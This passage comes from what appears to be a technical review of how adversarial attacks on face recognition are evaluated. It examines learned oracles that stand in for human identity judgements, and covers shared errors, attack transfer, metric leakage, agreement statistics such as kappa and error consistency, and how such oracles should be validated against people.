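A learned oracle can also combine several systems. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) uses five commercial services to label photographs, and then tests the same five services on those labels. The photographs come from web searches for a list of names, which also return many pictures of other people. Each service compares all the faces found under one name and gives every pair a confidence score, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. Photographs of the same person form a block of high values in the resulting matrix, and the matrix's leading eigenvector picks out the largest block. A face gets that name as its label if most services place it in this block.

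Using the services' own matches to label the photographs they are tested on is less circular than it sounds, because the labels can still reveal a service's errors. Suppose one service fails to match two photographs of a sprinter but matches both to twenty others. Both photographs stay in the block, so the pair is correctly labelled "same person" and the failed match counts as an error.

To check the labels, one researcher spent 200 hours labelling about 60,000 faces by hand. The automatic labels agreed with about 99.5% of the hand labels for celebrities and 97.8% for Olympic athletes, whose photographs often included goggles or grimaces. The test slightly underestimated the services' error rates. One likely reason is that it discards names for which it can't find exactly one clear identity, and those names tend to have the difficult photographs.

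An adversarial edit would defeat this safeguard. An edited photograph of the sprinter may score low against all the others, leaving no third photograph to connect it to the group. If the edit works on three of the five services, the vote removes the image from the block, and the failed matches are dropped from the test instead of being counted as errors. Knott and colleagues say their method is unsuitable wherever recognition systems struggle, for instance with identical twins, surgical masks or extreme age differences.

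A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, can stand in for people more directly. In SCOOTER, the study of whether altered photographs of objects look real, Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for participants and asked it to rate each image on the same scale. A negative rating means that the image looks altered. Rating all 2,966 images from one attack would cost about $4.90 with GPT-4o, compared with $293 for a human study. GPT-4o gave 96% of the unaltered photographs a positive rating. The last column below shows how many altered images it rated negatively.

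| Attack | Mean human rating | Mean GPT-4o rating | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |
| DA | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |

GPT-4o was a reasonable screen for four of the six attacks, but it labelled most of AdvPP's images as real photographs, while people on average leaned towards "modified". GPT-4o still flagged about 84% of all the altered images, because only about 240 of the 6,924 came from AdvPP, so an overall accuracy figure would obscure this weakness.

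GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might do better. But SCOOTER asked whether an image looked real, and a realistic picture of the wrong person would pass. An identity oracle would have to judge whether two photographs show the same person, which SCOOTER didn't test.

### When the oracle makes the same mistakes as the system

Suppose an attacker edits one photograph in each of 100 mated pairs, and the system rejects 60 of the edited pairs. People judge that 40 of those 60 still show the same person, so the human-confirmed attack success rate is 40%. The evaluator then replaces the people with a recognition network. The edits also fool this network in half of those 40 pairs, so it confirms only 20. It also wrongly accepts 2 of the 20 pairs that people judged to no longer show the same person. The evaluator therefore reports 22 successes instead of 40.

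In general, let E be the number of edits that fool the system and K the number of those that people confirm. If the oracle rejects a share m of the K and passes a share p of the rest,

reported successes = (1 − m) · K + p · (E − K)

Here the formula gives 0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 22. The table shows its results for other oracles on the same 60 edits.

| Oracle | Passes, of the 40 people confirm | Passes, of the 20 people reject | Reported successes |
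|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the system under test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A network that shares half its errors | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| A network with a 10% error rate on both kinds | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| A network with a loose cut-off | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Label inheritance | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A network whose errors cancel out | 25 | 15 | 40 |

A copy of the system can never confirm a success, because it rejects every pair that the system rejects. Label inheritance accepts every edit, so it is the most tolerant oracle possible. Depending on the oracle, the same 60 edits can therefore count as anywhere from 0 to 60 successes. Even a correct total doesn't show that the individual labels are correct, since the network whose errors cancel out gets 30 of the 60 labels wrong.

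The oracle's accuracy on ordinary photographs reveals little about m. Suppose the network that shares half the system's errors is right about 90% of unedited pairs, both mated and non-mated. An evaluator might use those rates to correct its answers, with the same formula that adjusts for ordinary human error:

(22/60 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.33

That is 20 of the 60 edits, which is further from the true 40 than the uncorrected 22. The correction assumes that the oracle misses 10% of identity-preserving edits, but it misses 50% of those evaluated here, because the evaluator looks only at edits that have already fooled a similar network.

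Shared errors can also change how systems rank. Suppose two systems are equally vulnerable, and each rejects 60 pairs, of which people confirm 40. If the oracle resembles the first system and shares half its errors, but shares only 10% of the second's, the evaluator reports 22 successes against the first and 38 against the second, so the first looks much more robust.

A recogniser can also mislabel edits that contain no attack. Kakizaki and Yoshida tested their purely cosmetic edits on two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. If either network had served as the oracle for their set of 100 people, it would have labelled about a quarter of these edits as no longer showing the right person. Some of the edits may have altered the faces, but a new hair colour alone shouldn't change a person's identity.

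### Why impersonation needs a different cut-off

For a dodging attack, a stricter cut-off makes the oracle reject more of the edited faces, so it confirms fewer successes.

An impersonation example has to pass two checks: the oracle must match the edited face to the source and must not match it to the target. A more lenient cut-off makes the first check easier to pass and the second harder. Suppose the system accepts an edited face as the target, and the oracle gives that face a similarity of 0.45 with the source and 0.35 with the target. The face passes both checks only if the cut-off lies between those two values.

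| Oracle's cut-off | Still the source? | Also the target? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Yes | Yes | Not counted, because the face seems to resemble both people |
| 0.40 | Yes | No | Confirmed impersonation |
| 0.50 | No | No | Not counted, because the source's identity seems to be lost |

A loose cut-off inflates dodging results but can reduce the number of confirmed impersonations. The evaluator could instead ask only which of the two people the face resembles more, but then a morph that resembles both would be counted as a clear likeness of one.

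The errors that an oracle shares with the system also differ between dodging and impersonation. In dodging, both networks wrongly reject the source, while in impersonation both wrongly accept the target, so the oracle labels the face as a likeness of the target. Kakizaki and Yoshida found that about 30% of the impersonations they made against VGG16 also worked against ResNet50, and about as many in the other direction. If one of these networks were the oracle for attacks on the other, it would label about 30% of the edited faces as the target, even if every onlooker still saw the source. An evaluator who checked only the source would notice neither this error nor the faces that really had come to resemble the target.

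### What transfer reveals about shared errors

An attack that transfers to the oracle produces exactly this problem, so transfer rates give an idea of its size. Shapira and colleagues took the images made to fool each network and ran the other six on them. Let ASRᵢⱼ be the success rate, on network j, of images made against network i. The transferability score for network i is

Tᵢ = 1/(N − 1) · Σ ASRᵢⱼ / ASRᵢᵢ, summed over every j other than i

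and T is the average of Tᵢ over all N = 7 networks. A T of 1 means that the attack works as well on other networks as on the one it was made for.

The next table gives T at the highest budgets. Multiplying T by the average success rate on the attacked network gives a rough success rate on another network. This is also roughly the share of edited images that the other network would reject if it served as the oracle. The last column gives the same kind of bounds as those derived from the human study's averages.

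| Attack | Dataset | T | Success on the attacked network | Rough success on another network | Successes the other network would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | LFW | 0.76 | 54% | 41% | 13% to 54% |
| BoundStyle | VGG-Face | 0.86 | 63% | 54% | 9% to 46% |
| DiffPrivate | LFW | 0.43 | 65% | 28% | 37% to 65% |
| DiffPrivate | VGG-Face | 0.68 | 84% | 57% | 27% to 43% |

The result for BoundStyle is probably near the lower end of the range, because an edit that greatly lowers the score on one network is likely to lower it on others. If so, the second network would discard about three quarters of the successes on LFW and a larger share on VGG-Face.

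The discarded successes were not necessarily all real. Suppose an "attack" replaced Anna's photograph with one of Ben. Nearly every good network would reject the pair, so T would be close to 1, even though no network had made a mistake. We should expect high transfer both when networks share a weakness and when an edit has changed who the photograph shows.

BoundStyle could be an example of either. Its edits reshape and age the face, and people accepted only a third of the faces at the highest budget. DiffPrivate's lower scores fit the earlier evidence that it relies partly on pixel noise. Such noise tends to work best on the network it was designed for.

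Low transfer is better evidence than high transfer, because if an edit had turned the face into somebody else's, other accurate networks should also reject the match. When Shapira and colleagues attacked convolutional networks with DiffPrivate on LFW and passed the images to SwinT, which has a different design, SwinT still accepted 90% to 97% of the pairs. Most of those images presumably kept a good deal of information about the person. However, people accepted only 47% of DiffPrivate's images at the same budget, so SwinT would be a much more lenient oracle. A network can use detail that people overlook, so this difference alone doesn't establish which is right.

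At the highest budget on LFW, an average second network would pass about 59% of BoundStyle's images, while human participants passed 33% of the ones they were shown. A learned oracle can therefore share errors with the system and still be too tolerant by human standards.

Transfer also depends on the attack's settings. DiffPrivate normally stops as soon as it fools the network it is attacking. When Shapira and colleagues disabled this early stopping and ran the attack for 70 steps, T on LFW rose from 0.43 to 0.61. Pushing the score well past the threshold seems to make an image more likely to fool other networks. An oracle that shares few errors with the attacked network under one setting may therefore share many more under another.

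### When the oracle is part of the training

An oracle can fail by accident because it resembles the system, but it can also fail because somebody has optimised images to score well on it. Li and colleagues call this second problem metric leakage. They train a network to repair blurred or noisy faces, using a loss that includes an identity term. That term normally compares embeddings from CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and they use ArcFace only to evaluate the results. In one experiment, they used ArcFace in the loss instead.

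| Measure | CLIP in the loss | ArcFace in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace distance from the original (lower is better) | 42.45 | 38.42 |
| Error in the position of facial landmarks (lower is better) | 2.750 | 2.895 |
| PSNR, closeness in pixel values (higher is better) | 26.26 | 25.92 |
| DISTS, difference in structure and texture (lower is better) | 0.1795 | 0.1858 |
| NIQE, unnaturalness of the image (lower is better) | 4.716 | 5.184 |

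Only the score that the training optimised improved. Li and colleagues explain that ArcFace learns to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which a restored photograph has to get right. The lower ArcFace distance is therefore no evidence of better identity preservation. The experiment doesn't establish that the faces became less recognisable either, because nobody asked people to judge this and the other metrics don't measure identity.

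Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, present a method that puts a target person's face into a photograph of somebody else while keeping the original expression and lighting. They used ArcFace to compare the results of eight earlier methods with 24 photographs of the target. One of those methods, InSwapper, scored 0.715, higher than the average of 0.677 for a real photograph of the target.

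A face can't, in any ordinary sense, resemble a person more than the person's own photographs do, so the score must be measuring something else. One explanation is that Cheng and colleagues gave methods of this type the average embedding of 24 other photographs of the target. By the averaging formula above, with ρ = 0.677 and n = 24, an image whose embedding equalled that average would score about 0.81. A real photograph scores lower because its pose and lighting move its embedding away from the average, but a face can be generated to match the average directly. As Cheng and colleagues point out, a generator trained with ArcFace in its loss would have a further advantage.

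Raters who saw photographs of the target and two unlabelled results chose MYSTIQUE's as more like the target in 98% of its comparisons with InSwapper, although MYSTIQUE had a lower ArcFace score, 0.601. FaceDancer had the lowest ArcFace score of the eight, 0.394, but did better with the raters than InSwapper, winning 19% of its comparisons. On computer-rendered faces, whose true shape the researchers knew, InSwapper largely kept the jawline of the person whose face it was replacing.

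These choices are evidence about which image is the better likeness, but they don't establish whether raters would have called InSwapper's faces a different person. Raters may also have favoured whichever image looked more real, since their answers about likeness and realism agreed in 87% of trials. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a higher ArcFace score means a closer likeness.

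The direction of the bias depends on what the attacker optimises. If the loss rewards images that the oracle still accepts as the source, as the auxiliary term in Song and colleagues' attack does, the evaluation will count too many successes. If the oracle is one of the substitute networks the attacker tries to fool, the evaluation will count too few. ArcFace is a particular risk because attackers often use it as a substitute or target and evaluators often use it as the oracle.

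### What the remedies leave unsolved

The simplest precaution is to keep the oracle out of the loss. Li and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both use ArcFace only for evaluation, and the latter use a different recogniser, AdaFace, in their identity loss. The separation may be incomplete, because training against one recogniser can raise the score on another without making the face a better likeness. In the restoration experiments, adding the CLIP term alone improved the ArcFace distance from 46.13 to 44.87. This could be better identity preservation or a weaker form of leakage, and we can't tell which from the score. An evaluator who tries many settings and keeps the one with the best oracle score is also optimising against the oracle, though more slowly.

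An attack can still transfer to a separate oracle. Choosing an oracle with a different architecture helps against some attacks, as SwinT's results on DiffPrivate suggest, but it helps much less against BoundStyle, whose success on each of the other networks was usually within 5 to 15 percentage points of the original. Different training data might help more. The results of Shapira and colleagues don't show whether it does, because their seven networks came from the same toolkit, which trains on the MS-Celeb-1M collection, and three of them share an architecture. Kakizaki and Yoshida's two networks differed in both architecture and original training data, and 30% of the impersonations still transferred.

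Voting among several networks reduces errors only if the networks make different ones. Suppose each of five oracles rejects 30% of the 40 identity-preserving edits in the earlier example. If their errors are independent, a majority rejects about 16% of the edits, or between six and seven. If all five reject the same edits, the majority rejects 12, as many as a single oracle would. Including the system under test in the vote increases the error, since it has already rejected all 40. If the other four oracles are independent, only two of them need to be wrong for the majority to be wrong, and the vote rejects about 35% of the edits, or 14. The rapid test by Knott and colleagues includes the tested services in the vote, which does little harm on ordinary photographs but would matter a good deal under attack.

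An evaluator could also clean the image before passing it to the oracle. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, raised a network's accuracy on DiffPrivate's images by up to 36.6 percentage points. On BoundStyle's images, it lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, so cleaning mainly helps when the attack relies on pixel noise.

A network trained to resist attacks could also serve as the oracle, but it may be too tolerant. When Shapira and colleagues made DiffPrivate images against an ordinary RepVGG network at the highest budget on LFW, that network accepted 38.0% of the pairs, and a version retrained with their defence accepted 88.9%. In their study, people accepted 47% of the DiffPrivate images. The retraining teaches a network to keep the original label however much the edit changes the face, so using it as an oracle would be close to label inheritance.

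## Measuring whether a learned oracle agrees with people

An evaluator who lets a trained model label attacked faces needs evidence that the model agrees with people. A claim of agreement can mean any of four things:

- The model is right as often as people are.
- The model gives the same answer as people on each pair.
- The model ranks pairs from most to least alike in the same order as people.
- The model relies on the same features of the face as people do.

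To label attacked faces, a learned oracle must give the same answer as people on each pair, and equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this. For example, two judges can each get 90 of 100 pairs right but make their mistakes on different pairs.

| | Judge B right | Judge B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A right | 80 | 10 |
| Judge A wrong | 10 | 0 |

If a panel of people and a network each judge identity in 100 pairs of faces with 90% accuracy, but never err on the same pair, the network will be wrong about the identity the panel perceived in 20 pairs.

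### Raw agreement, kappa and error consistency

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two judges give the same answer, here 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from two independent judges, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose people and a network judge 100 attacked mated pairs.

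| | Network: "same" | Network: "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: "same" | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| People: "different" | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. Independent judges with the same totals would agree on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of the pairs, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, apply the same formula to whether each judge was right or wrong, and call the result error consistency. In the first example, two independent judges with 90% accuracy would both be right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18 = −0.11, so their errors coincide slightly less often than chance would predict.

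The two measures can differ greatly on the same data. Suppose half the pairs in the first example are mated, and each judge's errors fall equally on mated and non-mated pairs. Both judges then answer "same" half the time, and kappa for their answers is 0.60, although their error consistency is −0.11. Kappa is higher mostly because both judges usually get the recorded identity right. It gives little evidence about whether one judge could replace the other on difficult pairs.

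The two measures are identical when calculated only on attacked mated pairs. Every inherited label for these pairs is "same", so under these labels an answer is wrong exactly when it is "different". An evaluator can therefore calculate kappa on these pairs without first deciding whether the inherited labels are true.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen networks on altered pictures of objects. People tended to err on the same pictures as one another, and the networks did so even more. But error consistency between people and networks was close to zero on line drawings and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Although these networks date from 2020 or earlier and were not trained to recognise faces, the result shows why agreement among several networks cannot replace a comparison with people.

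### What a value of kappa means

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets error consistency, measured by kappa, as the probability that one judge copies another's answer, assuming the judge otherwise answers independently with the same overall accuracy. A kappa of 0.6 then corresponds to copying 60% of the answers.

This interpretation becomes less reliable when the judges differ in accuracy. In *STYLEAT*, people got about 85% of unedited mated pairs right and the networks about 99%. Their answers must differ on at least 14% of the pairs, so raw agreement can be at most 86%, while independent judges with the same accuracies would agree on 84.3%. Error consistency therefore could not exceed 0.11, even if people missed every pair that the networks missed. If one judge makes no errors, error consistency is zero however many the other makes.

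Klein and colleagues recommend choosing test items that people get right about half the time. Error consistency then equals the probability that the model copies a person's response, regardless of the model's accuracy. Face attacks can supply such items, since people accepted just under half of the pairs at some of the budgets in *STYLEAT*.

Precise estimates also require many pairs. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a 95% interval for error consistency still spanned about 0.2 with 400 trials. To calculate an interval from real data, an evaluator can resample the original pairs with replacement many times, recomputing kappa each time. For the worked case with 100 attacked pairs, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.44 to 0.76. When Klein and colleagues calculated intervals for published comparisons, the general gap between people and networks remained, but many differences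 between individual networks were not statistically significant.

### Correlation with graded ratings

If people rate the pairs on a scale instead of answering yes or no, an evaluator can correlate each pair's average rating with the model's similarity score. In a study by Phillips and colleagues, for example, participants rated 84 pairs from 1 (sure they are the same person) to 5 (sure they are different people), and a network scored the same pairs.

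Correlating scores across all the pairs at once can mislead. Suppose people and a network each separate mated from non-mated pairs with a d′ of 2, but their scores are otherwise unrelated. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, the overall correlation would be 0.5, even though the network's scores did not indicate which mated pairs people found harder. Calculating the correlation separately for each kind of pair avoids this problem.

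*Twin identification over viewpoint change* (Parde, 2022) compared a network's scores with ratings from 87 participants. The image pairs showed the same person, two people from similar demographic groups, or identical twins, and the angle between the two views also varied. Human and network scores correlated significantly in six of the nine resulting combinations, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.63. Squaring these gives the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common, which was between 14% and 40%.

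Even a perfect correlation with people's judgements wouldn't make the network a usable oracle, because correlation doesn't determine the cut-off for accepting a face. A network could rank every pair exactly as people do and still accept faces that they reject.

### The ceiling set by disagreement among people

People disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can agree with them. Suppose, on every pair, 90% of people give one answer and 10% give the other. An oracle that gave the majority's answer would match a randomly chosen person 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen people would match each other only 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An oracle that matched individuals 85% of the time would agree with them slightly more often than another person would. On pairs that divide people 60 to 40, the highest possible agreement with individuals falls to 60%.

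Comparing the oracle with a panel's majority vote removes some of this noise. The appropriate benchmark is then how often a second panel, recruited the same way, reaches the same majority.

### Why the test pairs matter most

Every measure of agreement depends on the pairs used to calculate it. Suppose a validation set contains 950 ordinary pairs and 50 attacked ones. The model agrees with people on 98% of the ordinary pairs (931) but only 50% of the attacked pairs (25), so overall agreement is 95.6%. A model that disagreed with people on every attacked pair would still reach 93.1%, and one that agreed on all of them would reach 98.1%. The overall figure is therefore almost useless for judging whether the model can label attacked faces.

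Real systems can perform well on ordinary pairs of faces and still differ from people on altered ones. Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, tested six commercial systems that outperformed typical participants on standard matching tests. Pairs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the systems too. But when the researchers transformed one face in a pair to look like a different sex or race, the systems matched pairs that people would not. The best systems on the ordinary tests produced the most matches of this kind, so choosing an oracle by its accuracy on ordinary photographs could select the one least like people on edited faces.

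A cut-off set on ordinary pairs can also fail by rejecting generated faces. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini reconstruct the covered part of each face in photographs of 91 US senators wearing face masks, then used ArcFace to compare the results with official portraits. The table gives the share of pairs that ArcFace rejected at cut-offs set on ordinary photographs.

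| False match rate | Ordinary mated pairs rejected | Reconstructed faces rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000% | 8.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% | 28.6% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0049% | 52.3% |

The figures for ordinary photographs must be extrapolations, because 100 pairs are too few to observe a rate of 0.0049%. The contrast is still large, and a newer network, AdaFace, gave similar results. The reconstructions also varied between attempts, and 100 ChatGPT reconstructions of one senator had ArcFace scores from 0.29 to 0.54. Based on the published mean and spread of scores for different people, the strictest threshold is about 0.42, so roughly half of these reconstructions would pass.

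Some of these rejections may be correct, because the image generator had to guess the lower half of each face and some of its guesses may look like somebody else. Cooper and Farid didn't ask people to judge the reconstructions, so we can't tell from their results whether ArcFace disagreed with human observers. The results do show that error rates measured on ordinary pairs are a poor guide to how often a network will reject generated ones.

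### The same answer for different reasons

If a model reaches its answers the same way people do, we can expect it to keep agreeing with them when the faces change. But agreement alone doesn't show that it does. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which put a list in the same order by different steps. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that people and a network use similar strategies.

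If an attack changes only part of a face, such as the nose, a recogniser may accept the result because the rest of the picture is a copy of the original. *Envisage* (Agarwal and Bhrany, 2026), a paper on previewing the results of nose surgery, describes this problem in an earlier system that redrew the whole face and then restored the original pixels outside the surgical area. The similarity score was 0.509 with the restored pixels and 0.023 without them. The lower score is about what ArcFace gives for two strangers.

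The recogniser and human observers might both answer "same" after a small change to the nose, but they could disagree when another attack also redraws the surrounding area. An evaluator can test for this by including edits to different parts of the face and to the whole face, and reporting agreement separately for each.

### Face pairs on which networks disagree

Networks trained for different purposes often rank ordinary face pairs in a similar order, which makes it hard to tell which network best matches human perception. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (May 2026), Guo, Schütt and colleagues therefore constructed what they call controversial pairs, on which six networks disagreed. All six networks used the VGG-16 architecture but were trained differently.

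| What the network learned to do | Training images | In the best group overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person | Photographs of faces | Yes |
| Name the person | Computer-rendered faces | No |
| Reproduce the image from a compressed code | Photographs of faces | No |
| Reproduce the image from a compressed code | Computer-rendered faces | No |
| Recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind the image | Computer-rendered faces | Yes |
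| Name the object | Photographs of objects and animals | Yes |

The researchers started with random faces and used gradients to adjust the face generators' internal codes until the networks' predictions diverged. They also trained a second copy of each network from a different random start. The procedure favoured pairs on which the two copies made similar predictions but different networks did not, so that disagreement was more likely to come from the training task than from chance.

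The 864 participants each saw 12 groups of six pairs, every group twice. They dragged the pairs along a vertical scale that ran from "same person" to the most dissimilar pair in the group. Guo and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between each participant's ordering and each network's. They used three kinds of face: rendered faces seen from the front, rendered faces turned to different angles, and photorealistic faces made with StyleGAN3.

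On randomly chosen frontal faces, no two networks differed significantly. On the controversial frontal pairs, four networks clearly outperformed the other two, which were trained on rendered faces to identify people or reproduce images. For these two tasks, training on photographs gave better results than training on rendered faces, even though the test faces were rendered.

The three best networks were statistically indistinguishable across all the conditions. Guo and colleagues suggest that these training tasks encourage a network to represent stable properties of what an image shows while giving less weight to changes such as viewpoint and lighting. Learning to reproduce an image requires a network to keep more information about those changes.

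The network that learned to name people from photographs is the closest of the six to the usual learned oracle. It performed best overall on the StyleGAN3 faces, but when the two faces in each pair were turned 45 degrees apart, it had the lowest correlation on random pairs and the second lowest on controversial ones. BoundStyle also uses StyleGAN3, and one of its main edits turns the head, so an oracle's agreement with people could vary considerably within a single attack.

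No network reached the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible performance given the differences among participants. On frontal faces, the network trained to name people from photographs fell short of this ceiling by 0.15 with random pairs and 0.29 with controversial ones, on a transformed correlation scale. Testing only random pairs would have made this network look closer to people than it is on pairs where the networks disagree.

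Guo and colleagues gave each network an advantage by using whichever of its 16 layers best predicted the other participants' judgements. Mid-level layers did best on frontal faces and late layers on StyleGAN3 faces. A learned oracle normally uses only the final embedding, which may agree with people less well. VGG-16 is also an old design, so the study doesn't show how today's recognisers would rank.

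Its method would still be useful for validation. An evaluator could generate edits that one candidate oracle accepts and another rejects, then ask people which oracle is right. The test should also include random edits, because performance on deliberately difficult pairs doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

### A model trained on human similarity judgements

Another approach is to train a model directly on people's answers. Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *AlignFace*, edited photographs of 120 people, changing between 3 and 15 of 20 attributes such as lip colour, jaw width and hair length. Each question showed an original photograph and two edited versions, and participants picked the version that looked more similar to the original. Seventy-eight people each answered 120 of these questions, and another 611 compared the images by one attribute at a time.

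AlignFace estimates how much two faces differ in each attribute, then combines those differences into an overall distance. It picked the same image as most people in about 87% of the held-out questions, compared with 50% for random guessing. The other figures below are calculated from the published gaps between AlignFace and each alternative.

| Model or measure | Type | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
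| AlignFace | Trained on these human judgements | 87% |
| DreamSim | General image similarity | 80% |
| CLIP | General image and text model | 79% |
| ArcFace | Face recognition | 75% |
| LPIPS | General image similarity | 75% |
| CosFace | Face recognition | 72% |
| FaceNet | Face recognition | 70% |
| SSIM | Closeness of image structure | 70% |

The three face recognisers did no better than general measures of image similarity. Huang and colleagues suggest this could be because the recognisers had smaller training sets and were not trained on text. Another explanation is that the recognisers are built to identify people, so they learn to ignore some of the changes in hair, make-up and skin that participants had to compare.

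The test seems to have been small. The published gaps correspond exactly to 53 correct choices out of 61 for AlignFace and 57 out of 76 for ArcFace. If those are the real counts, CLIP's lead over ArcFace comes from three questions, and the models may not all have received the same test. AlignFace also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of question. When Huang and colleagues trained it on faces from one collection and tested it on another, agreement was 81%.

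The 87% applies only to relatively clear cases, because Huang and colleagues removed questions on which between 30% and 70% of people chose the same image. Removing them makes a model that is good at easy comparisons look better. Suppose a fifth of all questions were ambiguous and the model matched the majority on half of them. Its overall agreement would be 0.8 × 87% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 80%. The actual effect is hard to estimate, because the paper reports removing 6,510 answers while its totals fall by only about 1,350. The excluded cases matter a great deal for attacked faces, because an edit that gradually changes someone's identity must pass through a stage at which people disagree.

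### Similarity and identity

A larger problem with using AlignFace as an identity oracle is that its participants never judged identity. A person can choose one of two edited faces as more similar to Anna when both still look like her, or when neither does. A model could therefore match every choice in the data and still be unable to predict when people stop recognising a face as Anna's. An evaluator would have to collect separate "same person" judgements to find that cut-off.

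People may also judge similarity and identity from different features. When participants compared faces from their own ethnic group, hair length influenced their similarity judgements most, with about 20% of the total weight. But a haircut can make someone look very different in a photograph without making anyone doubt who it is. For faces from another group, overall face shape mattered most and hair length mattered much less, so a single model of similarity may suit some observers better than others.

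A recogniser can also give a high score to two faces that don't look especially alike. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) describes pairs of different people that a commercial recogniser scored above a threshold based on twins. Another network, built to measure facial similarity, scored none of those pairs above its own twin threshold. That network isn't a human judge either, but the disagreement is a reason to validate an oracle on the specific question it will be used to answer.

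### One person's check of a recogniser's matches

*Contamination at the Operating Point*, an audit from November 2026, used a recogniser to flag 510 of the 3,567 people in IJB-C as probably also in the WebFace42M training set. One annotator then judged whether each of 100 flagged matches showed the same person, using three additional images from each side and without seeing the similarity score.

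| Similarity score | Matches judged | Confirmed as the same person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 to 0.55 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 13 | 69% |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 9 | 78% |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 7 | 71% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.80 to 1.00 | 9 | 78% |

After weighting by the number of flags in each range, the confirmation rate was 69.2%, with a 95% interval from 56.8% to 81.7%. The annotator couldn't judge the other 42 matches, usually because the training image had no usable face. Counting all of these as false would lower the estimate to 50.7%, and counting them all as true would raise it to 79.5%.

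Above 0.55, a higher score made little difference to how often the annotator confirmed a match. The annotator confirmed 21 of 29 matches (72%) between 0.55 and 0.70, and 14 of 19 (74%) above 0.70. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but they do not suggest that raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 would lead a person to accept a much larger share of the recogniser's labels.

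The audit also shows how a calibrated error rate can fail on new images. The researchers had chosen the cut-off of 0.52 so that only 0.1% of people absent from the training set would produce a match. That should give about four false flags among 3,567 people, or at most about 29 allowing for up to eight photographs per person, but the confirmation rate implies around 157. The calibration images came from the training set, whereas the test photographs were of a different kind. Blank and badly blurred training records also produced many matches, and 30 records accounted for 184 of the 510 flags.

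Some of the rejected matches could still be correct. In Edakoth and colleagues' study of lookalikes, untrained reviewers recognised only 67% of mated pairs, so a confirmation rate of 69% doesn't prove that the other 31% show different people. The annotator had more photographs, which should have helped, but with only one annotator we can't measure how much people disagree or estimate a ceiling on agreement.

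The audit also doesn't measure overall agreement, because the annotator saw only pairs that the recogniser had accepted. The data can't show how often a person would accept a pair that the recogniser had rejected. In a dodging evaluation, such pairs are successful attacks that a learned oracle would wrongly discard.

### What a validation would have to show

A learned oracle should be tested on edited faces that have already fooled the system under test, since those are the images it will label. People should judge the same pairs as the oracle. The validation should report separately how often the oracle rejects a face that people accept and how often it accepts one that they reject, so the sample needs many faces that people accept and many that they reject. If the oracle wrongly rejects 5 of 100 faces that people accept, the 95% interval for that error rate is about 2% to 11%.

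The evaluator should set the oracle's cut-off before the test, using images that are not in the test set. The evaluator should also report how well two human panels agree with each other, which gives a realistic ceiling for the oracle's agreement with people. Faces that divide the panels should stay in the data as a separate category. An oracle could reasonably abstain on them, but a validation that leaves them out can't justify using the oracle to label such faces later.

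Reporting agreement separately for each attack, edit budget and demographic group would show whether the oracle does poorly on any of them despite a good average. When the oracle is used to compare two recognition systems, its error rates also need to be similar on the edits that fool each system, or its errors could distort the ranking.

How accurate an oracle needs to be depends on its use. An oracle that rejects 10% of the faces people accept might be accurate enough to show that an attack succeeds more than half the time, but it would be a poor basis for ranking two attacks whose success rates differ by three percentage points.

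### How long a validation lasts

A validation applies only to the attacks and settings it covered. A new generator, a larger budget or a different stopping rule can produce faces on which the oracle behaves differently. For example, DiffPrivate's images transferred better after a longer run, so an oracle that labelled images from the shorter run correctly might mislabel those from the longer one. If attackers start optimising their images against the oracle, its earlier validation no longer applies. The oracle also needs retesting whenever it changes, including when a commercial service releases a new version.

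A safer approach is to collect some human judgements in every evaluation. Let the oracle label all the images and have people label a random sample. The corrected share of identity-preserving edits is

corrected share = oracle's share on all images + (people's share − oracle's share on the sample)

Suppose the oracle accepts 70% of 10,000 attacked faces. In a random sample of 400 of them, the oracle also accepts 70% but people accept 60%, so the corrected share is 60%. Because the sample comes from the current attack, the estimate doesn't depend on the oracle having the same error rates as last year.

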